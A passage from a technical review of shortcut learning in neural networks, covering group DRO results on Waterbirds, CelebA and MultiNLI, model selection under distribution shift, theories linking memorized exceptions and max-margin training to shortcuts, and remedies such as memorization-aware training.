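Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find a preference for shortcuts even in linear networks, if the examples form clusters of very unequal size. Take clusters whose centers are at right angles to each other and one unit from the origin, with 45% of the data in each majority cluster and 5% in each minority cluster. Their formulas give these values for the features that point toward the two kinds of cluster:

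| Variance within clusters | Learning speed, majority : minority | Final weight, majority | Final weight, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7 : 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.4 : 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

When clusters are tight, the network learns the majority's feature much sooner but ends with similar weights on both features, so stopping early creates most of the imbalance. When clusters are spread out, the imbalance remains however long training lasts. Lim and colleagues also argue that the imbalance can persist under methods that control the network's margin, which is evidence against explaining shortcuts by a preference for large margins alone. Their theorems cover linear networks trained with squared error, and their evidence for ReLU networks and ResNet-18 is experimental.

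### The experiment on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

The best evidence that regularization can make a shortcut worse comes from the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained BERT on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. They trained the networks in three ways. The first used the usual settings and ran until the networks fitted the training set. The second raised the weight penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The third stopped after one pass through the images, or three through the sentence pairs.

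They combined each of these with two objectives, standard training and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest average loss among the groups. The group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each example's update by its group's weight. It adds less than 5% to the running time, but it requires a group label for every training example.

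Each cell below gives accuracy on the training set and then on the test set, in percent:

| Setting and dataset | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, Waterbirds | 100.0 / 97.3 | 100.0 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Usual settings, CelebA | 100.0 / 94.8 | 100.0 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
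| Usual settings, MultiNLI | 99.9 / 82.5 | 99.3 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty, Waterbirds | 97.6 / 95.7 | 99.1 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
| Strong weight penalty, CelebA | 95.7 / 95.8 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping, Waterbirds | 86.2 / 93.8 | 80.1 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping, CelebA | 91.3 / 94.6 | 87.5 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
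| Early stopping, MultiNLI | 91.5 / 82.8 | 86.1 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

The table has no row for MultiNLI with a strong penalty because stronger penalties gave similar or worse worst-group accuracy there. Some early-stopped networks scored higher on the test set than in training, possibly because the training scores were averaged over a pass through the training data while the network was still improving.

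With standard training on Waterbirds, the average test score fell only from 97.3% to 95.7% under the strong penalty and 93.8% under early stopping. The worst group's score fell from 60.0% to 21.3% and 6.7%. Splitting the worst group's test error into training error and generalization gap shows what happened:

| Standard training on Waterbirds | Training error, worst group | Generalization gap, worst group | Test error, worst group |
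|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Strong weight penalty | 64.3 | 14.4 | 78.7 |
| Early stopping | 92.9 | 0.4 | 93.3 |

Regularization narrowed the gap, as intended, but it did so by preventing the network from fitting the exceptions, so the failure moved into training error. The worst group is probably the 56 waterbirds on land, since 35.7% is 20 of 56 and 7.1% is 4 of 56. These images make up 1.2% of the training set, so getting all of them wrong adds little to the average loss, while fitting them requires larger weights or longer training. The background rule fits 95% of the images without either. Minimizing the average loss under a strong penalty therefore leaves many of the 56 misclassified.

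Early stopping removed more than memorized labels. Under the usual settings, the network correctly classified about 60% of new waterbirds on land. A rule based only on background would get all of these wrong, so some of what the network learned by fitting the exceptions carried over to new birds. The early-stopped network was close to that rule, which would score 95% on average and zero in the worst group.

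Worst-group accuracy fell less on CelebA and MultiNLI. On CelebA, the strong penalty lowered it by 3 points and early stopping lowered it by 16. On MultiNLI, early stopping made almost no difference. Regularization therefore doesn't always make a shortcut worse, but under standard training it didn't fix one in any of these experiments.

### Regularization with a different objective

The same regularization gave very different results with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% with the strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping. Under the usual settings, group DRO helped by 17 points on Waterbirds, but it gave no benefit on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, because the networks fitted every group almost perfectly and no group still had a high training loss. A regularized network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong.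 The gains in worst-group accuracy came with a drop of at most about 3 points in average accuracy on new examples.

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest groups had the widest generalization gaps. In the group DRO network on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the 3,500 or so landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

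A simpler approach, called upweighting, draws training examples equally often from each group. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with the other two objectives, trying several penalties for each and choosing the settings and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. The cells give average and then worst-group test accuracy:

| Dataset | Standard training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
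| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Upweighting did nearly as well as group DRO on the image datasets, but it did worse than standard training on MultiNLI. Equal sampling doesn't account for some groups being harder to fit than others.

### Choosing a model

Average validation accuracy favors shortcuts because it weights each group by its share of the data. Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 6.7% to 60% adds only 0.6 points to the Waterbirds average, and losing one point on everything else would cancel that gain. Of the six CelebA networks in the first table, the one trained with the standard method and a strong penalty has the best average accuracy, 95.8%, but only 37.8% accuracy in its worst group. A developer who chose by worst-group accuracy would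 pick the early-stopped group DRO network, giving up 4 points of average accuracy to gain about 50 points in the worst group.

Worst-group selection can't help much if every candidate relies on the shortcut. In the second table, standard training reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds even with worst-group selection over a range of penalties and stopping points, against 60.0% under the usual settings. The selection rule mattered because it let a developer recognize the better objectives. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) even calls any method for coping with shifted data incomplete if it comes without a way to select models. In its comparison on seven collections of data from several sources, carefully tuned standard training did as well as the best of nine such methods.

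Choosing models by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, at least for the validation set, and enough minority examples to measure that accuracy. The Waterbirds validation set has about 1,200 images. If it had the same skew as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. For a model with a true accuracy of 80% on such birds, the measured accuracy would then have a standard error of 11 points, compared with about 3 points on the balanced set that Sagawa and colleagues built. If a developer compared 20 such models with independent errors, the best would almost certainly score 93% or more on those 14 birds by luck.

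Finding more minority examples can take a lot of work. One in 86 Waterbirds training images shows a waterbird on land. A developer who already has the class labels can check only the waterbirds, of which one in 20 is on land, but collecting 100 such images would still mean checking about 2,000 waterbirds, and the training set has only about 1,100. Someone must also first suspect that the background is a shortcut.

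The group labels don't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO with a strong penalty still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% for standard training.

Where group labels are missing, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) selects models by worst-class accuracy instead. This requires only class labels, but it can miss a shortcut completely. On a validation set with the Waterbirds skew, a classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on both classes. Worst-class accuracy helps more when the minority examples make up a large share of one class.

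### Whether held-out accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Selecting models by held-out accuracy is still reasonable when it tracks accuracy on shifted data, as it does in many cases. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor rules to large neural networks, and plotted their held-out accuracy against their accuracy on shifted data. On a scale that spreads out percentages near 0 and 100, the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a reproduction of its test set, and 98% for models tested on satellite images from later years.

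Training choices hardly affected the slope or position of the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. Changing the regularization, stopping at different points or training on 1% to 80% of the data moved a model along the line, but not off it. This supports tuning for held-out accuracy, since shifted accuracy rises too, but none of these changes gave a model better shifted accuracy than its held-out accuracy predicted.

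Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at a hospital outside the training set ranged from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks pretrained with different random seeds, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every pretrained network, the retrained versions with higher held-out accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital, though the differences in held-out accuracy were small. A training method that forces copies of a model to rely on different features produced a wider range of models and made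 the trend obvious.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed the inverse trend. When they plotted all the pretrained networks together and kept only the models retrained for ten passes over the data, the trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar held-out scores but widely varying scores on shifted data. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data peaked at different stopping points, so they conclude that held-out validation is poorly suited to both early stopping and choosing between models.

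The two findings are compatible, because models can differ in more than one way. In the worked example, the cue is right 95% of the time and the intended feature 92% of the time. A model that follows the cue on a fraction w of inputs and the intended feature on the rest has a held-out accuracy of 92 + 3w percent, and an accuracy of 92 − 87w percent when the cue is reversed. Increasing w therefore lowers reversed-cue accuracy by 29 points for each point it adds to held-out accuracy. If the models differ instead in how well they recognize the intended feature, both accuracies rise together. Miller and colleagues mostly studied shifts that leave the main cues intact and models that differ greatly in skill, which makes a rising line more likely. Teney and colleagues compared versions of one network with nearly equal skill, so differences in reliance on cues were easier to see.

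Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment on Colored MNIST, where a digit's color is a cue for its label. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy on data with a weaker color cue. The two rose together when there was no label noise, and also when early stopping kept the models from fitting it, so early stopping is useful against noise fitting even where a shortcut is present. The safest course for a developer is to plot held-out against shifted accuracy for the candidate models, keeping different stopping points separate, before using either score as a proxy for the other.

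### Mitigation methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly try to get the benefit of group DRO with fewer group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods into those that need group labels for the training set, such as group DRO, those that need them only for the validation set, and those that need none. Just Train Twice and Deep Feature Reweighting need them only for the validation set. Just Train Twice trains a first model, treats its mistakes as probable minority examples, and gives them more weight when training a second model. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network on a small balanced set.

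Just Train Twice and Deep Feature Reweighting both depend on the order in which networks learn features. Just Train Twice relies on the first model learning the shortcut before the intended feature, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem. Deep Feature Reweighting relies on the inner layers having learned both features. If an extreme cue has suppressed the intended feature, the inner layers may contain too little of it for retraining the last layer to help much.

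Methods that train without group labels often still use them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares, including those trained without group labels. The published scores of such methods may therefore be higher than a developer without group labels could expect.

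Without group labels, the gains over standard training are real but smaller. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports these worst-group accuracies on the usual Waterbirds and on a version whose training set has no minority images:

| Method | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| CVaR DRO (minimizes the loss of the hardest examples) | 73.1 | 58.0 |
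| Learning from Failure (gives more weight to examples a biased model gets wrong) | 79.1 | 61.5 |

The scores in the first column vary by up to 7 points between runs, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. Every method did much worse when the training set contained no exceptions, because there was little evidence that the background was the wrong feature.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods under harder and more realistic conditions, with little data, a very strong spurious correlation, and a validation set with the same skew. The validation set had too few minority examples to choose models and settings reliably. An automated tool that finds the groups by clustering maps of the image regions a model uses struggled with complex features and very small groups. The most consistent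 method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which changes training images just enough to reverse the model's prediction and adds the changed images to the training set. Bender also introduced that method, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

A model with good worst-group accuracy on held-out data may still have poor worst-group accuracy on shifted data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines shifts in which the relation between the label and the data's source changes, as when hospitals have different disease rates. Across five random seeds, worst-group accuracy before the shift was not strongly correlated with worst-group accuracy after it. The size of the shift was a much better predictor.

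Success on one benchmark also does not carry over reliably to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To explain such disagreements, they measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model normally and another with more weight on small groups, then took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models assigned to the worst group's correct labels. A positive value means that reweighting helps. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose value is closest to that of one's own data. A value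 near zero suggests that the worst group's errors have some other cause, such as harder examples, but computing it requires group labels.

Pretraining on larger datasets has not removed the problem. Sagawa and colleagues tested only pretrained networks, and Hermann and colleagues found the same sensitivity to backgrounds in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained networks followed a different line from others on wildlife photographs but the same line on CIFAR-10 and satellite images. Pretraining did not make scores on Camelyon17 more predictable. RoBERTa, despite its stronger pretraining, did no better than BERT on the worst group of online comments in Ravuru and Srivastava's study. Much of the recent evidence on images comes from ResNet-50 and smaller networks, so it is weak evidence of how the largest current models would perform.

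## Whether memorized exceptions make shortcuts harmful

With the usual settings, standard training on Waterbirds produced a network that classified every training image correctly and got 40% of new birds in the worst group wrong. Several papers connect these two results. They argue that the network memorizes the exceptions to its shortcut and then has no reason to learn anything better. The argument runs as follows:

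1. The network learns the shortcut early, and the shortcut classifies the majority examples correctly. Most of the remaining training loss comes from the minority examples.
2. The network can lower that loss by learning the intended feature, which would also work on new minority examples. It can also lower it by memorizing each minority example through details that no other example shares.
3. If the network memorizes them, the training loss falls almost to zero. Training changes a network only in response to loss, so the network stops improving while it still relies on the shortcut.

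In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compare memorizing a shortcut's exceptions to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the center by adding an extra orbit for each planet that did not fit. If memorizing exceptions is what lets a network keep its shortcut, a network that cannot memorize should learn the intended feature.

### A small example

The linear model from the discussion of benign overfitting can show when this happens. Suppose it is trained on 100 examples. An intended feature agrees with the label in all of them, while a shortcut feature agrees in 90 and disagrees in the other 10. As before, each example also has its own feature, which the model can use to memorize it. Training ends at the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every example an output of at least 1 in the direction of its label.

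The table shows how much each feature contributes to the output when the intended feature has size 1, meaning its value is always +1 or −1. On a new minority example, the shortcut works against the intended feature and the example's own feature has no weight, so the output is the intended feature's contribution minus the shortcut's. A negative output is a wrong answer.

| Setting | Intended feature | Shortcut | New minority example |
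|---|---|---|---|
| No own features | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Own features of size 10, shortcut of size 1 | 0.405 | 0.238 | 0.167 |
| Own features of size 10, shortcut of size 10 | 0.268 | 0.580 | −0.312 |
| Own features of size 10, shortcut of size 10, 50 minority examples | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

If the examples have no features of their own, the model can fit the 10 exceptions only by ignoring the shortcut. If they do, and the shortcut feature has large values, the model memorizes the exceptions and gets every new exception wrong, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight. This model puts weight on the shortcut and the examples' own features, and a reduced weight on the intended feature. The squares of these weights sum to 0.27, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the intended feature.

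Memorizing exceptions is not always harmful, though. When the shortcut is no larger than the intended feature, the model still memorizes, but it classifies new minority examples correctly. The same is true when half of the examples are exceptions, because the shortcut is then useless and gets no weight.

The model can also rely on the shortcut without memorizing anything. Suppose there are no own features, the shortcut has size 10, and training minimizes the sum of squared errors plus 100 times the sum of squared weights. The contributions are again exactly 0.268 and 0.580. In general, own features of size s affect the shared features in the same way as a penalty of s². The penalized model gets the 10 exceptions in the training set wrong, while the other model memorized them, but both make identical predictions on every new example. Here, preventing memorization helps only if the remaining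 errors still raise the training loss enough to change the model's weights.

### Larger models under reweighted training

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether a greater capacity to memorize makes a shortcut worse. They used reweighted training, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally. On CelebA they trained a small ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they took features from a fixed, pretrained network, passed them through up to 10,000 random combinations, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The errors below are for the worst group, in percent:

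| Dataset and model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, large networks | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0 | 42.4 at best |

Average test error, by contrast, improved with size on both datasets. The large models fitted the blond men and the waterbirds on land perfectly in training, but made the most errors on those groups in new images. The small models learned something that worked for all the groups. The large models didn't, although they could have learned the same thing and memorized the training examples it didn't fit.

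To find out why, Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority. Each example has 100 noisy readings of the label and 100 much cleaner readings of the shortcut attribute. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut readings with pure noise, or instead made the groups equal in size, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. So on this dataset, increasing model size did harm only when the shortcut was informative and the minority was small.

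Sagawa and colleagues explain this by proposing that large models tend towards the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. Averaging the 100 readings of the label gives the right answer about 84% of the time, so a model that uses only the intended feature must memorize about 480 of the 3,000 examples. The shortcut readings reveal the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that uses the shortcut must memorize only the 300 minority examples. If the groups were of equal size, a model that uses the shortcut would have to memorize 1,500.

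They prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many noise features, which play the part of the own features in the small example. If n is the number of training examples, n_min the number in the minority and σ² the squared length of an example's noise, then some classifier that uses only the shortcut fits the training set with squared weights of at most

γ₁² + γ₂ n_min/σ²,

while every classifier that fits it with only the intended feature has squared weights of at least

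γ₃ n/σ².

The γs are constants. When the minority is small enough, the shortcut classifier has the smaller weights, and training favors small weights. The theorem shows that the large model's worst-group error is then at least two thirds, while that of a model without noise features is below one quarter. The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance of at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, so it proves that the effect can occur but does not estimate its size in real data.

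Reweighting fails in the large model because every training example already has almost no loss. Group DRO gave no benefit on CelebA under the usual settings for the same reason. Sagawa and colleagues point out that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, the weights on the examples don't affect the final solution. In the small example, counting the 10 exceptions more heavily would also leave every number in the table unchanged.

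The number of memorized examples can't explain every shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that the intended feature in this synthetic dataset is noisy, so even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. In a photograph, hair color alone determines whether someone is blond. A model that used only hair color would have nothing to memorize, but networks trained on CelebA rely on gender anyway. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a noisy intended feature need not hold, and suggest that a large model might also avoid an accurate intended feature because that feature is more complex.

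### When the intended feature is always right

Bayat and colleagues study this case. The label y is +1 or −1, and an attribute a equals y with probability ρ in training and with probability 0.5 in a shifted test. A model sees the input

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε).

Here x_y is the intended feature and x_a is the shortcut feature. The number γ sets the shortcut's size, and ε is a list of d random values, with standard deviation σ, that differ from one example to the next. The researchers train a linear classifier with a weight penalty that shrinks towards zero as the number of examples n grows. Their theorem, for ρ above 0.501, covers a new input x and the classifier's answer ŷ(x):

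- If σ goes to zero, so that there is nothing to memorize with, Pr[ŷ(x) = y] → 1.
- If σ stays above zero, d is much larger than log n, and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m = ρn is the number of majority examples, Pr[ŷ(x) = a] → 1.

The classifier fits the whole training set with or without the random values. Without them it ends up using the intended feature, but when they are present it follows the shortcut on every new input. If ρ is 0.9, the shortcut classifier has a training error of zero, a held-out error of 10% and an error of 50% on the shifted test. Its generalization gap is therefore 10 points and its shift gap is 40, although it follows a single rule on new data.

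In a simulation with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5, both classifiers learned the shortcut first. The classifier without random values then switched to the intended feature as it began to fit the minority. The other used its random values to fit the minority and did not learn to classify new minority examples.

The conditions for the second result look too weak, and it is safer to read the result with the stricter conditions of the theorem its proof relies on. That theorem, by Puli and colleagues, requires d to be larger than a multiple of k log(3n), where k is the number of minority examples, and k to be less than a tenth of n. Requiring only that d exceed log n leaves out the factor k. If there were far fewer random values than exceptions, the classifier could not memorize the exceptions and would have to use the intended feature to fit them.

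The other result depends on the vanishing penalty, which forces the classifier to fit every training example. Without random values, it can do that only by using the intended feature. With a penalty that does not vanish, the classifier could misclassify the exceptions, as the penalized model in the small example did. So the theorem does not imply that a developer can remove a shortcut just by preventing a network from memorizing.

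The size of the example-specific values also decides whether memorizing is benign. Bayat and colleagues show this on a regression task with noisy targets and no shortcut. With small random values, the model learned the true curve and used the values only to fit the remaining noise. With values ten times as large, it learned the curve only partly and relied on the random values for the rest. Without any random values, it learned a distorted curve that passed through every noisy point. The small example behaves similarly. If each example's own features have size 1 instead of 10, the intended feature contributes 0.973 and the shortcut 0.022, so the model still memorizes a little, but this does no harm.

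Bayat and colleagues used TRAK to approximate the memorization score of each Waterbirds training image in a real network. Under standard training, the scores were higher in the minority groups than in the majority groups. Group DRO lowered them somewhat for waterbirds on land, and the researchers' own training method lowered them further and made them similar across groups.

That pattern follows from the argument, but it is weak evidence about cause. Rare images tend to have high memorization scores whether or not there is a shortcut, and a network that learns to recognize waterbirds on land can classify them with less memorization. Lower scores could therefore just as easily be a result of better learning as a cause of it.

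### Shortcuts in a model with fewer parameters than examples

Puli and colleagues instead blame a preference built into the usual training method. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, keeps falling as a model's outputs grow but never reaches zero. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of weights. This solution points in the same direction as the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1, so the small example describes it too.

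One experiment used a linear model with 300 parameters and 1,000 training examples. The intended feature was always right. The shortcut was ten times as large as the intended feature and was right for 90% of the training examples, but only 10% of the test examples. The other 298 values of each input were random noise.

The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its training loss was around a billionth, so unfinished training can't explain the low score. The model was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. By those figures, it would have scored about 84% on an ordinary held-out test.

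This model has fewer parameters than examples, so it isn't overparameterized. Puli and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that shortcut learning doesn't require overparameterization. But their theorem still requires the number of input values to exceed a multiple of k log(3n), and the model needed enough capacity to memorize the exceptions. Only about 100 of the 1,000 examples were exceptions, so 298 noise values were plenty. They describe the model as using noise to overfit the minority.

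The proof constructs a set of weights by multiplying each minority example's noise by its label and adding up the results. These weights raise the margin on every minority example in proportion to d, the number of input values. Their effect on majority examples is random and grows only as √d. When d is large enough, a model can therefore classify all the exceptions correctly with little harm to the majority. On those exceptions, the noise contributes more to the output than the intended feature and the shortcut combined.

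The max-margin account and the memorization account describe the same solution. The preference for small weights favors the shortcut, and memorizing the exceptions lets a model that relies on it still get a perfect training score. Puli and colleagues review other theoretical work that is consistent with this. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) assumed an always-correct intended feature and no noise in the inputs, and concluded that standard training learns only the intended feature. Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) identified geometric properties of a dataset that make an overparameterized max-margin classifier put some weight on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues object that some weight on the shortcut isn't enough to cause failure, and give an example in which such a classifier still has 100% accuracy on the test. The small example with a shortcut of size 1 shows the same thing.

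### Shortcuts without memorized exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues found that models too small to memorize the exceptions do well on the minority only under reweighted training, which suggests that memorization isn't the main cause of the failure. When they repeated their experiments with standard training, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every size, and about 44% on Waterbirds. Small models trained this way got the exceptions wrong, as the regularized networks did in the earlier Waterbirds experiment. Adding a strong weight penalty gave similar or worse results.

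With reweighted training, a strong penalty did improve large models' worst-group error on all the datasets, but a small network still got the best result on CelebA. Memorization therefore does most of its harm by making reweighting ineffective. Reweighting puts more weight on training errors in the minority group, and a large model avoids those errors by memorizing the examples.

A later study tried to find the memorized exceptions inside a network. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with standard training. They attribute its poor results on minority groups to memorization by a small number of neurons (here, channels of the network), and describe both majority and minority groups as having high training accuracy. Their own figures, in percent, do not bear out that description:

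| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6 | 96.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8 | 35.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6 | 57.0 |

The network misclassified 52.2% of the landbirds on water in its training set and 64.3% of those in the test set, a generalization gap of 12.1 points. For waterbirds on land, training error was 30.4% and test error was 43.0%. Memorization can account for the gaps between training and test error, but not for errors on training images the network never learned to classify. One likely reason for the high training error is that the researchers kept the version of the network with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which may come from before it had fitted the exceptions.

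The experiments on neurons are more informative about what the network did memorize. You et al. ranked neurons by the size of their weights, or by how strongly they affected each group's loss, and set the top few to zero. Across these tests, removing up to three neurons changed training accuracy by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups and by as much as 12.0 points in the minority groups. Zeroing the three neurons with the largest weights changed training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points, but test accuracy on that group by only 0.3 points. If those neurons had held general knowledge about waterbirds, test accuracy should have changed too.

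These results call for caution, partly because the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so the 10.7-point change is about six images. For landbirds on water, the same removal changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy (2.2 points versus 1.6). A network that gets about half of a group wrong probably has many of that group's images close to its decision boundary, where almost any disturbance changes some answers. On CelebA, removing one neuron changed training accuracy by 10.2 points in the smallest group and by 0.3 to 4.9 points in the others, but attributing this to memorization would require a matching comparison with test accuracy.

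A developer can diagnose this by measuring training accuracy on the minority group separately. If it is near 100% and the group's held-out accuracy is much lower, the model has memorized the exceptions. Reweighting alone will then probably do little, and the developer would also need a strong penalty or one of the remedies below. If minority training accuracy is low, training has not forced the model to fit the exceptions, and changing the training objective is the natural first step.

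### Remedies

The simplest remedy that follows from the counting argument is to discard majority examples, so that a network using the intended feature has fewer exceptions to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest and used standard training on the remaining 3.4% of the CelebA images and 4.6% of the Waterbirds images. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA set had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. Among the reweighted networks trained on the full CelebA set, the smallest did best, with errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

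With the reduced data, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. They could still memorize all of their training images, but the shortcut no longer helped them, as in the small example with 50 minority examples. This is good evidence that memorizing is harmful mainly because it lets a model keep a shortcut. However, the method needs a group label for every training example and throws away most of the data.

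The other accounts lead to remedies that need fewer group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first for the same paper's standard training and then for its remedy:

| Remedy | Source | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large outputs | Puli and colleagues | validation set | 70.8 → 80.5 | 72.8 → 81.4 |
| Memorization-aware training | Bayat and colleagues | validation set | 72.6 → 88.1 | 47.2 → 90.5 |
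| Fine-tuning against a copy without key neurons | You and colleagues | validation set | 64.0 → 80.9 | 47.0 → 55.6 |

Standard training's worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 72.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 72.8% on CelebA, so a method's gain over standard training depends partly on how well the researchers tuned that baseline. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved standard training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points.

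Memorization-aware training, the method of Bayat and colleagues, uses predictions on examples that a network has not had the chance to memorize:

1. Split the training set into random halves and train a network on each, in a way that encourages it to learn the shortcut.
2. Have each network predict the labels of the half it did not train on. These predictions tend to be wrong for minority examples.
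3. Adjust the predicted probabilities for the networks' typical confusions between classes.
4. Train a new network, adding the logarithm of these probabilities to its outputs before computing the loss.

Suppose the held-out prediction gives a majority example's true label a probability of 0.9 and a minority example's true label a probability of 0.1. Before the new network has learned anything, its loss is 0.11 on the majority example and 2.30 on the minority one. The held-out prediction is added to the network's output and already contains the shortcut's information, so learning the shortcut again reduces the loss only a little, while learning whatever classifies the minority reduces it much more. Bayat and colleagues show on a small logistic regression that adding such a shift changes the solution that training approaches, whereas reweighting changes only the path towards it.

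The method scored 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA without any group labels, using inferred ones to select the model. On CivilComments it scored 68.1%, barely above standard training's 67.2%. Another method, which uses the same kind of held-out mistakes with group DRO, scored 88.1%, 89.1% and 72.2% on the three datasets. Most of the benefit may therefore come from using held-out mistakes to find the minority, whichever training objective follows.

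Puli and colleagues instead change the loss so that making a model's outputs ever larger no longer reduces it. One version, spectral decoupling, adds a multiple of the squared output to the cross-entropy. The majority examples, whose outputs grow quickly through the shortcut, then stop pushing the model to rely on it more. The researchers prove that, when there are fewer parameters than examples, a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example uses only the intended feature.

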